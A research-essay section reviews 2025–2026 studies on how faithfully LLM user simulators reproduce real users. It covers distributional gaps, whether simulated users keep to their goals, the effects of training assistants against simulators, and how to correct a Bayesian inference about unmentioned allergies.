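Evidence from customer service suggests that a real person in the allergy example would volunteer less than a role-played one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language-model simulators. Both groups played the customer, always with the same agent, in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In one of the paper's illustrations, a simulator opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a real customer says, "Hi, I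 need help with a return under Sarah." About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. However, the people were also acting from written instructions, and someone with a real allergy has more reason to mention it than someone playing a part.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares user simulators with people who had goals of their own. The real conversations, 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing, came from WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, and each of 24 simulators used these summaries to hold its own conversations with an assistant. A language model then described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation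 under six headings: requests, responses to the assistant, background information, style, and two standard schemes for labelling what each message does. The descriptions left out the topic so that two terse, demanding users would look alike whatever they asked for.

The researchers converted the descriptions into embeddings, sorted them into 500 clusters, and compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster. They measured the gap mainly with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose there were only two clusters, terse and chatty, and 60% of real users but only 10% of simulated users were terse. The midpoint would be 35% terse and 65% chatty, the two divergences would be 0.13 and 0.17, and the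 gap would be their average, 0.15.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b, mixed | 0.257 | 0.401 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users far more than one group of real users differs from another. UserLM-8b is a small model trained on the user messages in WildChat, so its training data overlaps with the test data, which inflates its results.

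Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding. Like them, it asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors. It rarely reproduced their terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders, and it added enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells that real users seldom include. Its gap from real users was 0.126 for requests and 0.550 for style. For background information, which covers whether people give the relevant facts at once or only when asked, the gap was 0.202, about seven times the difference between groups of real users. The allergy calculation depends on this kind of behaviour.

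Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design. The real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and people adapt to their conversation partner. The comparison between groups of real users doesn't include this effect, because both groups had used ChatGPT. The goal summaries also left out things the original users knew. But the clusters seem to capture behaviour, since human judges shown two descriptions from one cluster and one from another picked the odd one out 87% of the time.

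To reduce the gap, Mehri, Laban and colleagues mixed simulators by choosing one at random for each conversation. With fixed clusters, a mixture can never score worse than the average of its simulators, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is convex. It scores better than the best of two simulators only if they make different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did, but mixing them removed only about 9% of the coding gap that remained after allowing for the difference between real users. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a better simulator gave a worse result than using the better simulator alone.

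Complementary simulators are fairly hard to find. When researchers compared the simulators with each other, 30% of the pairs differed by less than 0.10, which is less than half the gap between the best simulator and real users. Changing the model that plays the user is therefore a weaker test than it seems.

An average gap also hides differences between groups of people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped 18 retail tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with simulated customers, then had real people act as the customers. The agent's success rates with simulated and real customers differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

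The simulators sometimes made the agent look worse than it did with real people. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. Selection explains some of this difference, because tasks chosen for five failures would probably go better in a sixth run even with the same simulator. Selection cannot explain the opposite result on tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, where the agent succeeded with only 39% of the Americans. However, each difficulty level had only three tasks.

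### Whether a more faithful simulator makes a better assistant

A simulator could differ from people in ways that don't matter to the assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulators and then letting people use the trained copies. One simulator was a larger Qwen model told to role-play a user with a given goal. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat. Language models that saw the goal scored each conversation, and the assistant, which never saw it, learned to raise those scores.

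The table shows average scores out of 100 for new conversations. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing simulator | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

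A researcher who both trained and tested with the role-playing simulator would see a 20-point gain and a negligible difference between the two kinds of training. Testing with the fine-tuned simulator shows a difference of almost ten points.

The results of the user study agreed with the second test. In the study, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side, choosing the better response at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained by role-play to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained by role-play 57.3% of the time.

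Making the role-playing simulator larger did not help much either. The best one was given a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user. The assistant trained with it beat the untrained one 61% of the time on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. Replacing the model behind the simulator with a newer one more than twice the size raised this to 63%, a difference within the margin of error. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate from 68% to 75%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently when told to role-play, but no more like a person, whereas fine-tuning a stronger model on real messages captures more of their variety.

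These results support using more faithful simulators, at least for small assistants and open-ended writing. On mathematics and programming, the two kinds of training did not differ significantly. The study measured which responses people liked, so it doesn't establish that the preferred assistant inferred their goals more accurately.

### Whether a simulated person keeps the same goal

Using Bayes' rule to multiply the evidence from different remarks assumes that one person with one goal made them all. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can hold a goal that nobody has written down. The model secretly picked one of ten numbers, or one of ten things such as animals, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After every answer, the researchers asked which item the model had picked, using a separate copy of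 the conversation so that the question did not affect the game.

GPT-4o changed its pick on 43% of turns when the pick was a number and 23% when it was a thing. Seed-1.6, the steadiest model, changed its pick on 17% and 11%. Each of the models from 2024 and 2025 changed its pick at least once in almost every game. Even so, a judging model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, so someone reading the transcript would have thought it had kept to one item.

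A likely reason is that the model had nowhere to store its choice. The conversation contained only questions and answers, so at each turn the model may have just named an item that fitted them. Training a Qwen model to keep its probabilities close to its initial ones cut the changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but it still contradicted itself in every game.

In most tests of goal inference, a profile in the prompt states the simulated user's main goal, which avoids the worst inconsistencies. But the profile can't cover every detail. If it specifies a lemon cake and doesn't mention icing, the simulated user may want icing in round two and refuse it in round six. The assistant would then be combining the wishes of what are effectively two different people. This problem affects a role-play likelihood less, because the prompt repeats the goal each time the system scores a remark.

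A simulator given a written goal does not always follow it. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divided each goal into parts, such as tasks, preferences and rules of behaviour, and used a language model to check after every turn whether the simulated user had followed them. Five open models failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts. In a hand-checked sample of failures by two small models, the simulator forgot or confused part of the goal in a third of cases, such as by asking to return two items when it should have exchanged one. Almost a quarter of the failures were contradictions, such as making up credit card details for a customer who had none to hand.

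The models were much better at pursuing tasks than at following rules about how to behave. On the hardest set of goals, Llama 3.3 70B attempted or completed 98% of its tasks but followed only 31% of its behavioural rules. The scoring exaggerates this contrast, because a model permanently fails a rule after one slip but gets credit for a task just by attempting it. Still, one such rule is to be a private person who reveals little, so a researcher who tells a simulated customer to keep quiet about an allergy cannot assume that it will.

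Showing the simulator its progress before each message raised the average score by up to 5.4 points, and training it to track its own progress brought the total gain to as much as 14.1 points. Qwen 2.5 7B gained the most, but it still followed only 34% of its behavioural rules on the hardest goals, up from 18%.

Standard checks can miss such failures. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, including a changed goal, missing requirements and a readiness to approve broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures each caught five or six. None detected when a simulated user favoured one assistant over its rivals, and users who approved broken work got higher combined scores than normal ones. The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, though they had designed both the faults and the measures.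 One reason faults are missed is that many measures compare whole populations. If two simulated shoppers swapped goals, the overall mix of behaviour would hardly change, but a test of goal inference would mark the assistant wrong about both shoppers.

### Fitting the simulator to real conversations

The user study by Suh and colleagues is the most direct evidence for fitting simulators to real conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) also found that GPT-4o's success on coding and mathematics fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when the paper's own model, UserLM-8b, played the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators on human conversations and on users' own reports of why they had written each message. With purpose-built simulators like these, an agent's success rate on τ-bench came within 10.3 points of the 63.6% the paper gives for real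 customers, while with three leading general models it was above 82%. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with an older agent, so some of the difference may be due to a better agent.

Fitting a simulator to people does not always make it more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that four specialised simulators resembled people less than the best general models did. They also wrote a prompt describing how real customers behave, which improved some of GPT-5-mini's habits but made it less realistic overall. A simulator can also talk like a customer without deciding like one, a distinction that *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) draws.

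Conversation logs pose a further problem for the allergy example, because they don't record what people left unsaid. Suh and colleagues, and Mehri, Laban and colleagues, both used goals that a language model had extracted from the conversations. Suppose 20 of the shop's 50 allergic customers mention the allergy at once, 10 mention it later and 20 never do. The logs would show 30 allergic customers, of whom 67% spoke up at once. After a first message that doesn't mention an allergy, an assistant fitted to these logs would put the probability of one at 1.0%. This is better than 0.5% but only a third of the true figure.

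### Tempering the likelihood and allowing an unknown goal

Tempering weakens the evidence by raising every likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.22 turns the simulated customers' 0.10 into 0.60, which corrects the inference from silence exactly. But any single power that weakens the evidence from silence also weakens the evidence from a plain statement, which the simulators did not exaggerate. Suppose one customer in 1,000 without an allergy mentions one anyway, perhaps while shopping for a friend. A real customer who mentions an allergy then has a 95% probability of having one, but the tempered assistant estimates 19%.

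Arnould and colleagues' results favour softer likelihoods, but they come from guessing games and murder mysteries. Qiu and colleagues' flight study, with 500 human participants, also offers some support. Both findings concern answers that may be wrong, which is a different problem from people omitting facts.

Adding an unknown goal to the list, such as GOOD's Unspecified Goal, helps when every listed goal explains a remark badly. It doesn't help when someone has an allergy but doesn't mention it, because "no allergy" explains the silence perfectly. The correct hypothesis is already on the list, but its probability is too low.

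The remaining option is to measure the disclosure rate among real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulators and repeating a smaller, varied set with people. The shop could ask a sample of customers at the end of their visit whether they have an allergy, then check whether the allergic ones had mentioned it in their first message. With 50 allergic customers, the estimated disclosure rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, easily small enough to tell 40% from 90%.
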